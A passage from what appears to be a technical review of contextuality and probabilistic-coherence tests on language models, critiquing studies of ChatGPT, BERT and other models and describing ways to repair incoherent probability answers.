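| Snow Queen or Finn woman | Beautiful or unattractive | Snow Queen, beautiful; Finn woman, unattractive |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | Kind or evil | Snow Queen, evil; Finn woman, kind |

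In the first three rows, the first character goes with the first characteristic, but in the last row the pairing is reversed. S_odd therefore has its maximum value of 4 for anyone who follows the story. Δ was 1.548 among the correct answers, so S_odd exceeded the bound by 0.452, with a 99.99% interval from 0.226 to 0.668. With the incorrect answers included, the excess was 0.279, and the interval was 0.008 to 0.506.

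Basieva and colleagues obtained larger effects with simpler choices. In one of their six experiments, which together involved 6,192 people, Alice is ordering a two-course meal and wants exactly one course to be high in calories. Each respondent chose her dishes for two of three courses: soup or salad, burger or beans, and cake or coffee. This has the same structure as the seer's puzzle, since three courses cannot all differ if each is either high or low in calories. The software rejected any answer that broke Alice's rule, so S_odd was exactly 3. It exceeded the bound by 1.36 for meals, and by 0.76 to 1.55 in four other experiments about clothes, presents, exercises and walking directions. In the sixth, about coloured figures, S_odd was 0.98 below the bound.

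The experiments show convincingly that human answers can be contextual, but the instructions fixed the relation between the two answers in every context, so only the size of Δ remained to be discovered. Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that the design did not guarantee a contextual result. Changing the proportions in their data by 0.07 each could have made the answers non-contextual, as would about two thirds of all possible sets of proportions. The result with the coloured figures confirms that the outcome was not guaranteed. Even so, the experiments reveal little about how people form opinions, because a contextual result required only that people obey the rule and have fairly balanced preferences among the permitted answers.

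People can also give contextual answers while holding definite opinions. In one model from Basieva and colleagues, each person has a settled preference for every course. The person gives the preferred pair if the rule permits it, and otherwise picks one of the two permitted pairs at random. Suppose that everyone wants soup, burger and cake. All three are high-calorie, and nobody may choose two high-calorie courses, so everyone picks at random and chooses each dish half the time in both its contexts. Δ is then 0, and S_odd exceeds the bound by 2, the largest possible amount.

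In both experiments, each respondent saw only one context for each set of choices. Someone who saw every context would remember earlier choices and might repeat or deliberately vary them. The answers from different contexts would then have an actual joint distribution. With a language model, the tester can keep the contexts separate by starting a new session for every reply.

### The sheaf-theoretic alternative

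Abramsky and others study the same problem using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local pieces of data combine into a whole. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (Ghose, 2025) distinguishes pieces that disagree where they overlap from pieces that agree on every overlap but still don't fit together. The sheaf approach originally applied the word "contextual" only when every overlap agreed, so it needs a correction to cover answers whose frequencies change between contexts.

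Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities*, explain the correction, which Emeriau and colleagues proposed. It compares two quantities:

- The *contextual fraction*, CF, is the smallest share of the data that one must set aside so that a single joint distribution can produce the rest.
- The *signalling fraction*, SF, is the smallest share that one must set aside so that, in the rest, each question has the same answer frequencies in all its contexts.

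With m contexts, the data count as contextual if

CF > 2m × SF.

The right-hand side allows for the worst case, in which a change in the frequencies disturbs every context independently. This gives the factor m. The 2 comes from how the proof measures the distance between distributions.

For the three boxes, CF is 0.4. Any fixed set of answers makes at least one of the three pairs match, but each pair matches only 20% of the time, so fixed answers can produce at most 60% of the data. If the "yes" rates are 0.5 in every context, SF is 0, and the data are contextual under both approaches. If each box's "yes" rate is 0.55 in one context and 0.45 in the other, SF is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.6, while CF stays at 0.4. The data are then no longer contextual under the sheaf criterion, but they still are under Contextuality-by-Default, because S_odd exceeds its bound by 0.2.

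The two approaches can give very different results. In Lo and colleagues' study of similar collections of ambiguous sentences completed by the language model BERT, 3.17% of the collections were contextual by the sheaf criterion and 82.9% by Contextuality-by-Default. The sheaf criterion is safer for someone who wants to avoid false claims of contextuality, but failing to meet it is not evidence that a joint distribution fits. Contextuality-by-Default gives an exact answer under its own definition, so it is the better main test for cycles of yes-or-no questions if the tester accepts that definition.

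### Influences that cancel

Whether to accept the definition depends on what we can infer from a contextual result about the process behind the answers. *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality* (Jones, 2019) gives the theory a causal interpretation. In Jones's models, each answer depends on the context and on a hidden state, which includes everything else that affects the answer, even chance. The causal influence of a change of context is the probability that the hidden state is one in which the change would alter the answer.

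A change in the "yes" rate shows part of this influence, but perhaps not all of it. If the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the change of context must alter at least 10% of the answers, but it could alter more. If a change of context turns 15% of the answers from yes to no and another 15% from no to yes, the "yes" rate stays the same although 30% of the answers have changed. Jones calls influences that work in opposite directions like this "hidden influences", and proves that answers are contextual exactly when every causal model of them must include some.

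Atmanspacher and Filk criticised Contextuality-by-Default because it allows for influences that change the frequencies but not for those that cancel out. Its defenders appeal to a "no-conspiracy" principle, which says that a reasonable theory will rarely contain influences that cancel exactly. Cervantes and Dzhafarov add that the known examples of hidden influences are artificial and that slight modifications to these examples reveal the influences.

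The defence is reasonable in physics, where distance can separate two measurements and an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but it is much weaker for people and language models. In the meal model, the rule forces a random choice between two permitted pairs, so the choice of soup depends on the other course. The influences cancel without special adjustment because the random choice is symmetrical.

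de Barros, Kujala and Oas (2015), in *Negative Probabilities and Contextuality*, describe a similar mechanism with a firefly. The firefly flashes inside a box with three translucent faces, and each flash lights up one half of each face. An observer can watch only two faces at a time, and choosing them releases pheromones that draw the firefly to particular corners. With the right corners, the two visible faces nearly always give opposite results. Each half of a face can still light up equally often whichever faces the observer watches, so the results are contextual, but there is nothing mysterious about the cause.

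Cervantes and Dzhafarov stress that "direct influence" is a mathematical term in their theory and need not match any physical or psychological mechanism. A language model reads both questions in the same prompt, so it is safest to treat contextuality as a mathematical term too. A contextual result rules out any explanation in which the neighbouring question changes only as many answers as the change in frequencies requires, but one question may still have an ordinary effect on the answer to another.

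### Answer frequencies and betting prices

A contextual result also does not imply a sure loss, because a model that answers "yes" to "Will it rain?" in 60% of its replies has not offered to buy or sell a ticket on rain at 0.60.

Answers can be non-contextual and still contradict each other. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to both "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry in London tomorrow?" Its answers never vary, so a joint distribution fits them perfectly and they pass the context test. The test treats the answers as events in their own right and doesn't account for the logical relation between the statements.

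Contextual answers can come from a model with coherent probabilities. Suppose a model forecasts "rain" or "dry" for two of the cities London, Paris and Madrid in each reply. It forecasts rain for each city half the time in every context, but its two forecasts differ in 80% of replies. These frequencies match those in the boxes example, so the answers are contextual. If the model also *stated* a probability of 0.8 that exactly one city in each pair would have rain, it would face the same sure loss as before. But the model might state 0.5 for every pair, which is coherent, and give different forecasts only because it takes the question as a request to pick the wetter city. The tester can distinguish these cases only by asking for the probabilities.

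## What context tests have found in language models, and how they go wrong

Tests of language models have found contextuality in anywhere from none of the cases examined to 71% of 52 million cases. The models differ, but most of the variation comes from how researchers ran the tests. The positive results usually have a simpler explanation, and at least one of the negative results was the only possible outcome of its test.

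### Animal sounds and the limit of 2

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to make the same choices between animals and animal sounds that 81 people had made in the earlier experiment. Each answer combined an animal with a sound, such as "the tiger growls". The researchers then calculated the CHSH value, which is three of the four correlations added together, minus the fourth, and compared it with the usual limit of 2.

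| Way of asking | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| One guided conversation | 4 | 4 |
| 81 repeats, with a request for imagination and originality | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| 81 repeats, without that request | 3.09 | 4 |

Aerts and colleagues conclude that the models' answers follow a non-classical kind of probability, as people's do. But as in the human experiment, the choices depended on the context, so the limit of 2 does not apply. These are ChatGPT's frequencies for the imaginative prompt:

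| Choice | In one context | In the other | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, not bear | 0.543 (growls or whinnies) | 0.667 (snorts or meows) | 0.124 |
| Tiger, not cat | 0.617 (growls or whinnies) | 0.148 (snorts or meows) | 0.469 |
| Growls, not whinnies | 0.482 (horse or bear) | 1.000 (tiger or cat) | 0.518 |
| Snorts, not meows | 0.951 (horse or bear) | 0.185 (tiger or cat) | 0.766 |

The changes add up to 1.877, so Δ is 3.75 and the limit rises to 5.75. The observed 2.25 is far below that. No answers could have exceeded the new limit, because four correlations cannot add up to more than 4. The same holds for a cycle of any length: once Δ reaches 2, a contextual result is impossible. For the plainer prompt, ChatGPT's Δ is about 4.5 or more. (One correlation printed for that prompt, 0.556, conflicts with the published frequencies, which give 1, but Δ is far above 2 either way.)

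The shifts are unsurprising because tigers growl and cats meow. A model choosing a good example picks the tiger when growling is an option and the cat when meowing is.

The value of 4 from the guided conversation is no better as evidence. If a model gives one fixed answer in each context, the value can reach 4 only if the model makes at least one choice differently in its two contexts. Each such change adds 2 to Δ, which raises the limit to at least 4. Gemini's 4 over 81 repeats could be contextual in principle, but Aerts and colleagues do not report the frequencies behind it. They also asked for many repeats within each of eight sessions, so a model had access to its earlier answers while producing later ones, and the 81 answers are not independent draws.

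Aerts and colleagues base their argument on Boole's conditions, which these frequencies need not satisfy because each of the four combinations of choices came from a different sample. They do not claim that anything travels between distant places, and they distinguish physical location from the context that gives words their meaning.

Sienicki (2026) raised several objections to the first version of the paper. A Bell test assumes that the hidden state does not depend on the choice of measurement, but a language model's internal state depends on the prompt, which contains that choice. A value of 4 cannot indicate stronger quantum entanglement, because quantum theory allows at most 2√2, or about 2.83. It is unclear what counted as one observation in the significance test on the human data.

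These objections are sound, but two of Sienicki's suggestions need qualifying. Sienicki suggests presenting the results as evidence of contextuality in the responses, but ChatGPT's frequencies rule out contextuality in the sense used here. Sienicki also suggests letting isolated copies of a model play Alice and Bob, with randomly chosen questions. That would be a proper Bell test, but two ordinary computers that cannot communicate are a hidden-variables model, so their answers must satisfy the inequality, apart from sampling error.

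Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025), in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, asked language models to interpret ambiguous expressions. Average CHSH values ranged from 1.2 to 2.8, and several runs gave 2.3 or 2.4. The paper cites work that separates ordinary sensitivity to context from true contextuality, but comparing a CHSH value with the classical limit of 2 cannot distinguish them. Chance could also put some runs above the limit. If the true value were exactly 2, made up of four correlations of 0.5 in size, about one run in nine would give 2.3 or more with 50 replies per context.

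### Fifty-two million cases from BERT

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, did allow for direct influence, in two ways, and the two corrections gave wildly different answers. They tested BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Given an apple and a strawberry, for example, BERT chooses the missing noun in three sentences:

| Sentence | The missing noun is | The sentence adds that |
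|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | The same one is round |
| 2 | Round | The same one is sweet |
| 3 | Sweet | The other one is red |

The three questions are which fruit is red, which is round and which is sweet. Each sentence answers two of them, so the questions form a cycle.

Lo and colleagues took 866,108 pairs of nouns from the Simple English Wikipedia and, for each pair, the five adjectives that most often described both nouns. Each pair gave 60 cases, one for every ordered choice of three of the five adjectives, for a total of 51,966,480. Of these cases, 0.148% were contextual by the sheaf criterion and 71.1% by Contextuality-by-Default.

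BERT makes only one prediction per sentence, and the words "same" and "other" supply the second answer. The correlations are therefore +1, +1 and −1 in every case, whatever BERT predicts. S_odd is always 3, its maximum, and the contextual fraction is always 1. Only the shifts in frequency can vary. Let eᵢ be the probability of the first noun in sentence i minus the probability of the second. Then

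SF = the largest of |e₁|, |e₂| and |e₃|,

Δ = |e₁ − e₂| + |e₂ − e₃| + |e₃ + e₁|.

The last term has a plus sign because "other" reverses the answer about red. A case is contextual by the sheaf criterion if SF is below 1/6, and by Contextuality-by-Default if Δ is below 2:

| Probability of the first noun in the three sentences | SF | Δ | Sheaf criterion | Contextuality-by-Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
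| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Contextual | Contextual |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.60 | Not contextual | Contextual |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.996 | Not contextual | Contextual |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.80 | Not contextual | Not contextual |

For a case to count as contextual, the sheaf criterion requires BERT's probabilities to be close to even in all three sentences, each between about 0.42 and 0.58. Contextuality-by-Default requires only that the probabilities stay fairly steady from sentence to sentence. In the second row, BERT favors the first noun by the same amount whatever the adjective, yet the case counts as contextual. The mismatch comes from the word "other", not from BERT's sensitivity to context.

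Most of the 52 million cases resemble the third row. In these cases, BERT gave the same noun a probability close to 1 in all three sentences, so SF was close to 1 and Δ was close to the boundary value of 2. One published example, with the nouns "series" and "sheep", counts as contextual because its Δ is 1.999, while another, with "prey" and "day", does not because its Δ is 2.035. A difference this small is not useful evidence about how the model handles language.

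When Lo and colleagues kept only the 1% of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, the percentages rose to 0.50% and 81.83%. They suggest that this link between meaning and contextuality may point to a use for quantum methods in language tasks. A more modest explanation is that BERT divides its probability more evenly between similar nouns, which tends to lower both SF and Δ. Because the correlations are built into the sentences, neither percentage measures how often BERT connects two answers in an unusual way.

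### Pronouns set by the experimenter

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) used more natural sentences and newer models in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*. In one item, a mechanic calls a customer to say that a repair is finished, and the model chooses "she" or "he" for the mechanic. The researchers added an earlier sentence about the same two people that used "her" or "his" for the customer. The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, so the model's choice should not change.

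The models' choice of pronoun for one person often changed a great deal when an opening sentence included a pronoun for another person. A feminine pronoun in the opening sentence made the models more likely to choose a feminine pronoun, and a masculine one made most of them less likely to do so. Unrelated opening sentences, such as one about the colour of the sky, mostly had much less effect. Without an opening sentence, the choices of four of the five models were correlated with common stereotypes about the roles, but these correlations mostly disappeared when the other person's pronoun was given.

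Kumar and colleagues then asked whether anything remained after allowing for these shifts. They took 180 pairs of sentences, treated the two pronouns as two questions asked in two orders, and applied the criterion for a cycle of two:

| Model | Pairs reported as contextual | Correct answers about whom the blank refers to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 74% |
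| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% |

The last column comes from a separate comprehension check with two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. If a model mistakes the mechanic for the customer, the opening sentence gives it relevant information, and repeating the customer's pronoun is reasonable. Some of the shifts may therefore come from misreading.

The percentages of contextual pairs have a more serious problem. The criterion needs the joint distribution of both pronouns in each order, but the models chose only the second one. The researchers set the first, which let them use a single prompt and read token probabilities directly. Their published formula for the correlation is

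4P₁P₂ − 2P₁ − 2P₂ + 1 = (2P₁ − 1)(2P₂ − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of a feminine pronoun. The right side is the product of the two average answers, which is the correlation of two *independent* answers. With this formula, no pair could ever be contextual. Let x and y be the average answers in one order, and x′ and y′ those in the other. No average exceeds 1 in size, so

|xy − x′y′| ≤ |x − x′| × |y| + |x′| × |y − y′| ≤ |x − x′| + |y − y′|.

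The left side is the change in the correlation, and the right side is the allowance for direct influence. The published formula would therefore have given 0% for every model, so the reported 19% to 52% must come from another calculation, which the paper does not describe.

A tester who sets the first answer can still build a proper joint distribution. Kang reads the model's own probabilities for the first question, puts each possible answer into the conversation in turn, measures the second answer after each, and then weights each branch by the model's probability of that first answer. The choice of weights can determine the test's result. Suppose a model chooses "she" 10% of the time for either sentence when it comes first. In one order, the second pronoun differs from the first 40% of the time, whichever the first was, and in the other order it differs 10% of the time.

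| Weights for the first pronoun | Change in the disagreement rate | Sum of the changes in the "she" rates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half "she", half "he", as the experimenter set them | 0.30 | 0 | Contextual |
| 10% "she", as the model would choose | 0.30 | 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 | Not contextual |

With the model's own weights, the rate of "she" for one sentence rises from 0.10 to 0.42 when it comes second, and the rate for the other rises from 0.10 to 0.18, but neither change is visible with equal weights.

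Sampling error could also account for many positive results. Kumar and colleagues collected at least 200 answers per setting, but counted any excess above zero as contextual, with no margin of error. If a model picks both pronouns by tossing coins, the change in the correlation and the changes in the two "she" rates are all zero apart from chance, which affects all three equally. The change in the correlation will still exceed the sum of the other two about 22% of the time. More data would not lower this rate, because all three changes shrink together. The study also counted a pair as contextual if either arrangement of the answer options gave an excess, which raises the false positive rate to about 39%.

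That figure describes coin tosses and is not an estimate for the real models. Large changes in the "she" rates make false positives rarer, and in GPT-OSS-20B many of the same pairs tested as contextual at three temperature settings, which chance alone would not produce. But without margins of error, nobody can tell how many of the reported cases are real.

Half the prompts listed the masculine option first, and half listed the feminine option first. For GPT-OSS-20B, 27% of the pairs were contextual with the masculine option first, compared with 3% with the feminine option first. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. Counting a pair as contextual only if it was contextual in both orders would have cut GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 3% at most.

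Position bias could explain this. If a model has no strong preference between the pronouns, a bias towards the first option might give an even split in one arrangement and nearly 100% "she" in the other. Nearly constant answers can show almost no contextuality. The temperature results fit this explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B had more contextual pairs at higher temperatures, where its answers varied more.

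The shifts in pronoun frequencies are the study's best-supported finding, and they matter for anyone who measures gender bias with isolated sentences. The claim that some effect of context remains beyond those shifts needs a new calculation with proper joint distributions.

### Nearly constant answers

Kang did build proper joint distributions, for 18 pairs of questions put to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Most of the pairs came from opinion polls or were adapted from them. The obstacle this time was saturation, which Kang defines as one answer having a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where the method reads the model's probabilities. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll hardly helped, since 7 of the 8 pairs tested that way were still saturated.

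A saturated model can pass every technical check. In this study, the two permitted answers received practically all the probability, and sampled replies agreed with the token probabilities. But fixed answers can produce only three results in the test for a cycle of two:

| Questions whose answer changes with the order | Change in the disagreement rate | Sum of the order effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
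| One | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

The answers are contextual only if the middle column exceeds the last one, which never happens here. In the second row the two are equal, so the result lies exactly on the boundary. Many of Kang's results look close to these rows. One pair had 0.981 in both columns, and another had 0.000 in both. No pair was certified as contextual, and two were too close to the boundary to classify.

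The QQ equality, which requires the disagreement rate to be the same in both question orders, failed for 13 of the 18 pairs. These failures mostly reflect a nearly fixed answer that flipped when the question order changed, though so many failures would be striking in a human survey.

The answer labels also had a large effect. For 13 of the pairs, the model answered with the letters A and B, and Kang asked each question with both assignments of letters to answers. For four pairs, the result of the QQ equality test depended on the assignment. In one case, the disagreement rate was 0.56 lower in the first question order than in the second under one assignment, and 0.92 higher under the other. Averaging the two differences gives 0.18, which could be mistaken for a moderate effect of question order, although the effect was much larger under each assignment.

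The tester still needs to average over both assignments, but should also report the result for each one, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

Saturation is harder to fix than to detect. Raising the temperature makes sampled answers vary more, but the amount of variation then depends on a setting the tester chose. Kang discusses combining several personas or models, which would be closer to a survey of different people, but this measures the group rather than how one model's answers relate to each other. For studying a single model, a better approach is to look for questions on which the model is undecided and drop the saturated ones before the main run.

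Results from one small model cannot show how common saturation is, but BERT's near-certainty and the repeated answers in the next study are further signs of it.

### A false positive from the wrong scale

Tuan (2026), in *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, tested language models on business decisions. Tuan co-founded the company behind the platform for which the work was done, and declares a commercial interest. The models made four yes-or-no judgments about invented cases: whether an action was permitted, whether it was risky, whether to escalate it, and whether the evidence was ready. The four questions form a cycle, and each reply answered two neighbouring ones.

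Four combinations of case and question set, two prompt styles and two models (Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B) made 16 groups. Each group had 12 replies in each of its four contexts. The estimated contextuality was zero in all 16 groups.

An earlier analysis of the same kind had reported positive values because it calculated Δ as the sum of the changes in "yes" rates, which is half the correct value.

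In one insurance case, Qwen had an S_odd of 8/3 and a Δ of 2/3. The two calculations are:

correct: 8/3 − 2 − 2/3 = 0

wrong scale: 8/3 − 2 − 1/3 = 1/3.

A simple pattern of answers produces exactly these numbers. Suppose every answer is fixed and the same in both contexts, except that one answer in one context changes in 4 of the 12 replies. Without those changes, three of the correlations would contribute 1 each to S_odd and the fourth −1, for a total of 2. The changes raise the fourth contribution to

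(4 × 1 + 8 × (−1))/12 = −1/3,

so S_odd rises to 3 − 1/3 = 8/3. The average of the changing answer moves by 2 × 4/12 = 2/3, which is Δ. The two effects cancel exactly, as they should, because only a direct influence is present.

If the answer changes in k of the 12 replies, S_odd is 2 + 2k/12 and Δ is 2k/12. The correct excess is zero for every k, but the wrong scale gives k/12. Gemma's result on the same case (S_odd = 23/6, Δ = 11/6) matches k = 11, and the old method gave an excess of 11/12. A larger direct influence therefore produces a more convincing false positive. A tester can catch this mistake by running the analysis on made-up data in which one otherwise fixed answer flips, and checking that the excess is zero.

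Both models' decisions did change with how they were asked. In the insurance case, Gemma's shift disappeared when the prompt gave it a neutral reviewer's role. In a healthcare case, an earlier version of the test didn't make clear whether "permitted" meant allowed in principle or ready to go ahead, and Qwen's answers about permission were split evenly. They became constant once the test asked about permission and evidence separately. Tuan notes that this is consistent with the original question having mixed two meanings, but does not prove it. Finding an ambiguous question like this is probably more useful to a company than a contextuality score.

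### When zero is the only possible result

We can learn little about the models from the corrected scores of zero, because every possible pairing of the recorded answers would have scored zero. Tuan shows this by calculating a ceiling, the highest score that any pairing could have produced.

Suppose that n replies in one context contain a "yes" answers to the first question and b to the second. The number of replies with two yeses, k, can be anything from the larger of 0 and a + b − n up to the smaller of a and b. The correlation is

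1 − 2(a + b)/n + 4k/n,

so the lowest and highest values of k give its lowest and highest values, L and U. The ceiling for S_odd comes from choosing an odd number of contexts to carry a minus sign, adding U for the others and subtracting L for the chosen ones, and keeping the largest total. Δ depends only on the "yes" counts, so it stays the same. If the largest total is no higher than 2 + Δ, the answers could not have been contextual however they were paired.

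When 12 replies each answer the same two yes-or-no questions, and each question gets 6 yeses, the number of replies with yes to both (k) can be anything from 0 to 6, and the correlation between the answers can range from −1 to 1. If the first question gets 12 yeses and the second gets 4, k must be 4, and there is no correlation to measure because the first answer never varies.

If a single answer in one context is constant, the ceiling for the whole cycle drops to zero. The eight answers, two for each question, can be arranged in a ring, with each answer linked to the other answer in the same reply and to the answer to the same question in its other context. Cutting the ring at the constant answer leaves a line with a copy of that answer at each end. Distributions that overlap along a line can always be combined into one joint distribution, and the two copies always match because they are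 the same constant, so the ring can be closed again.

In Tuan's data, both answers were constant in 56 of the 64 contexts, and one was constant in each of the other eight, so the ceiling was zero in every group. The models might still sometimes give other answers. An answer with a probability of 10% will be missing from all 12 replies about 28% of the time, so a larger sample might have left room for a positive score.

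A positive ceiling is not evidence of contextuality either. In Tuan's simulations, three artificial systems all had "yes" rates of one half and the same high ceiling, but their true scores were 0, 0.15 and 0.80. The true score is half the excess of S_odd over its bound. A firm conclusion can also require a lot of data. In the simulations, a deliberately cautious method with 8,192 replies per context still had a margin of error of 0.23, too wide to confirm that any system with a true score of 0.25 was above a threshold of 0.15. Resampling should give narrower margins, but 12 replies per context are too few for any method.

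### A checklist of faults

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test ignores direct influence | It compares S_odd with a fixed limit, such as 2, although "yes" rates differ between contexts | Add Δ to the limit; if Δ is 2 or more, no result can be contextual |
| The wording fixes how the two answers relate | S_odd has its maximum value in every case | Let the model give both answers freely, or report only the shifts |
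| The experimenter sets the first answer | The first answer has no measured frequency, or the correlation is just the product of the averages | Measure the second answer after each possible first answer, and weight by the model's own probabilities |
| The test ignores sampling error | Any excess above zero counts as contextual | Resample the replies and require the whole interval to lie above zero |
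| Labels or option order drive the answers | The verdict changes when the options swap places | Run both arrangements, average before applying the criterion, and report each one too |
| The answers are saturated | One answer has a probability above 99%, and results sit on the boundary | Screen the questions first and keep those on which the model is undecided |
| Δ is on the wrong scale | Fixed answers with a single flip give a positive score | Double the changes in "yes" rates, and test the code on made-up data |
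| The ceiling is zero | An answer is constant in at least one context | Report the ceiling with the score, and call the test uninformative |

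## What to do when no joint distribution fits

The response to a failed test depends mainly on whether the events can be checked together. If they can, anyone who accepts bets at the elicited probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens, and the tester can correct the probabilities or change how the model produces them. Otherwise, the probabilities may not need correcting, and it makes more sense to describe the model's opinion in a way that does not require a joint distribution.

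### Moving to the nearest coherent numbers

The cheapest remedy is to replace the answers with the nearest coherent set. This takes no further calls to the model, but the tester has to decide how to measure distance. Let qᵢ be the stated probabilities and pᵢ a coherent set. Three natural measures are:

- largest gap: max over i of |pᵢ − qᵢ|
- squared distance: Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: Σ [pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))]

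The last, from information theory, measures the extra surprise that someone who relies on qᵢ can expect if the true probabilities are pᵢ.

Hess and Levine (2024) prove in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* that measures like the second and third give exactly one nearest coherent set, as long as some coherent set lies at a finite distance. With the largest gap, more than one coherent set may tie for nearest. For the person who gave 0.60 to rain, 0.40 to a late train and 0.45 to both, the last two numbers must become 0.425, but rain can take any value from 0.575 to 0.625.

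For the five answers about the rain and the 8.15 train, the three measures give these repairs, rounded to three decimals:

| Event | Stated | Largest gap | Squared | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rain | 0.62 | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.608 |
| Not A | 0.44 | 0.405 | 0.394 | 0.392 |
| B: train late | 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.431 | 0.436 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.265 | 0.269 | 0.270 |
| A or B or both | 0.80 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
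| Squared-error penalty if it rains and the train is late | 1.228 | 1.243 | 1.223 | 1.209 |

The repairs differ by less than 0.02, but the last row shows that if it rains and the train is late, the numbers repaired by minimizing the largest gap incur a higher penalty than the original ones. The largest gap is therefore a poor guide to repair, although it is the right measure of what a bettor can win.

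The squared distance cannot fail like this under the squared-error penalty. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which are penalties that people expect to minimize by reporting what they believe. Each such rule has a matching distance, and the coherent set of probabilities nearest by that distance gets a smaller penalty than the original numbers whatever happens. The improvement is at least as large as the distance, which is 0.005 here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

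The choice of distance matters more when the stated probabilities are near 0 or 1. In an example from Hess and Levine, exactly one of three options will occur, and the stated probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. The Kullback–Leibler repair is 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. The squared-distance repair is 0, 0.305 and 0.695, which makes the first option impossible. The Kullback–Leibler repair lowers the 0.99 less because a drop to 0.695 would cut the odds from 99:1 to about 2:1. For the same reason, it never changes an answer of exactly 0 or 1, and if a model gives probability 1 to two exclusive options, every coherent set of probabilities is infinitely far away. Language models often answer 0% or 100% without good reason, so squared distance is the safer default for them.

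Dividing the answers by their total is another common repair, but it lacks the guarantee. Suppose someone gives 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.545 and 0.455, and the penalty if it rains is 0.413, slightly worse than the original 0.410. Subtracting 0.05 from each original answer instead lowers the penalty to 0.405.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried division on a small open model, Gemma-2-9b. They asked it for the probabilities of dice rolls and of their complements, whose true values are known. On 480 test questions, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.137 on average. Dividing each answer by their sum removed nearly all of this discrepancy, but the mean squared error went from 0.093 to 0.101, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Adjusting both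 answers by the same amount to make them sum to 1 would have been guaranteed to reduce the error by at least 0.0047. That minimum is only about a twentieth of the original error, because most of the error had nothing to do with incoherence.

### What a repair leaves in place

A repaired probability may still be badly wrong. If a model assigns probability 0.95 to rain and 0.15 to no rain in a place where it rains on three days in ten, the repair produces a coherent 0.90 and 0.10.

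A repair also assumes that the tester has correctly identified how the events are logically related. A program that treats courts "blocking" a restriction and "striking it down" as one event would change the earlier answers of 70% and 60% to 65% each, even though both were sensible. The tester should therefore reread the questions before repairing any answers.

Repairing the answers also leaves the fault in the model, and it will reappear with the next question. Repairing small groups of answers separately can miss the incoherence. Each of the three answers about rain in pairs of cities is coherent on its own, so separate repairs would leave the sure loss in place. Anyone who publishes repaired probabilities should keep the raw ones and report how much the repair changed them.

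### Combining frames and asking about events together

For a pure framing shift, the simplest remedy is to always use the same frame. This removes the cross-frame loss without extra calls, but the choice of frame is arbitrary. Averaging the answers from several frames avoids that choice but multiplies the number of calls. If the answers in each frame are coherent, the averages are too.

Averaging several answers about the same event repairs them, because their mean is the coherent number nearest to them by squared distance. Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead averages the log odds, so 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 combine to 0.27 rather than 0.30. Hess and Levine recommend this for someone correcting their own forecasts before a logarithmic score. For combining independent sources, they recommend the divergence with its arguments swapped, which gives the plain mean here. They prove that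 this version finds the most likely true probabilities if each source reports a frequency from its own trials and is weighted by the number of those trials. Answers from different frames do not meet that condition because they all come from the same model, so averaging them removes the arbitrary effect of the wording without adding evidence.

Frames with different numbers of questions need more care. In another example from Hess and Levine, a meteorologist who gives 40% to rain and 70% to clouds has already implied 30% for sun. Stating the 30% adds no information, but a repair that counts every stated number would give the meteorologist more weight for it. Hess and Levine suggest working out all the probabilities that each expert's answers imply and giving every expert the same total weight. A tester who puts the same questions in every frame can simply average the answers.

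Averaging cannot remove a fault that all the frames share, such as a pull of every answer towards the middle of the scale. Getting probabilities for all the related events in one reply can often remove such a fault, as the near-zero profit for the full panel of share-price questions showed. In the dice experiment, Zhu and colleagues improved both coherence and accuracy by putting an event and its complement in the same prompt. That prompt also let the model reason before answering, while the original required an intuitive number, so the reasoning may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

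Joint questions require someone to know in advance which events are related. A company that receives one question today and a related one next week can't ask both in one prompt, but it can include the earlier answer in the later prompt. If the earlier answer was bad, this will make the later one consistent with that error.

### Training against the sure loss

A developer who controls the model can try to remove the fault itself. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. The developer invents a set of basic outcomes, builds events from them so that the logical relations are known, collects the model's probabilities and solves the linear program. Nobody has to label the answers or wait for the events to happen, so the developer can generate a practically unlimited number of training problems. A second model could search for problems on which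 the first does badly.

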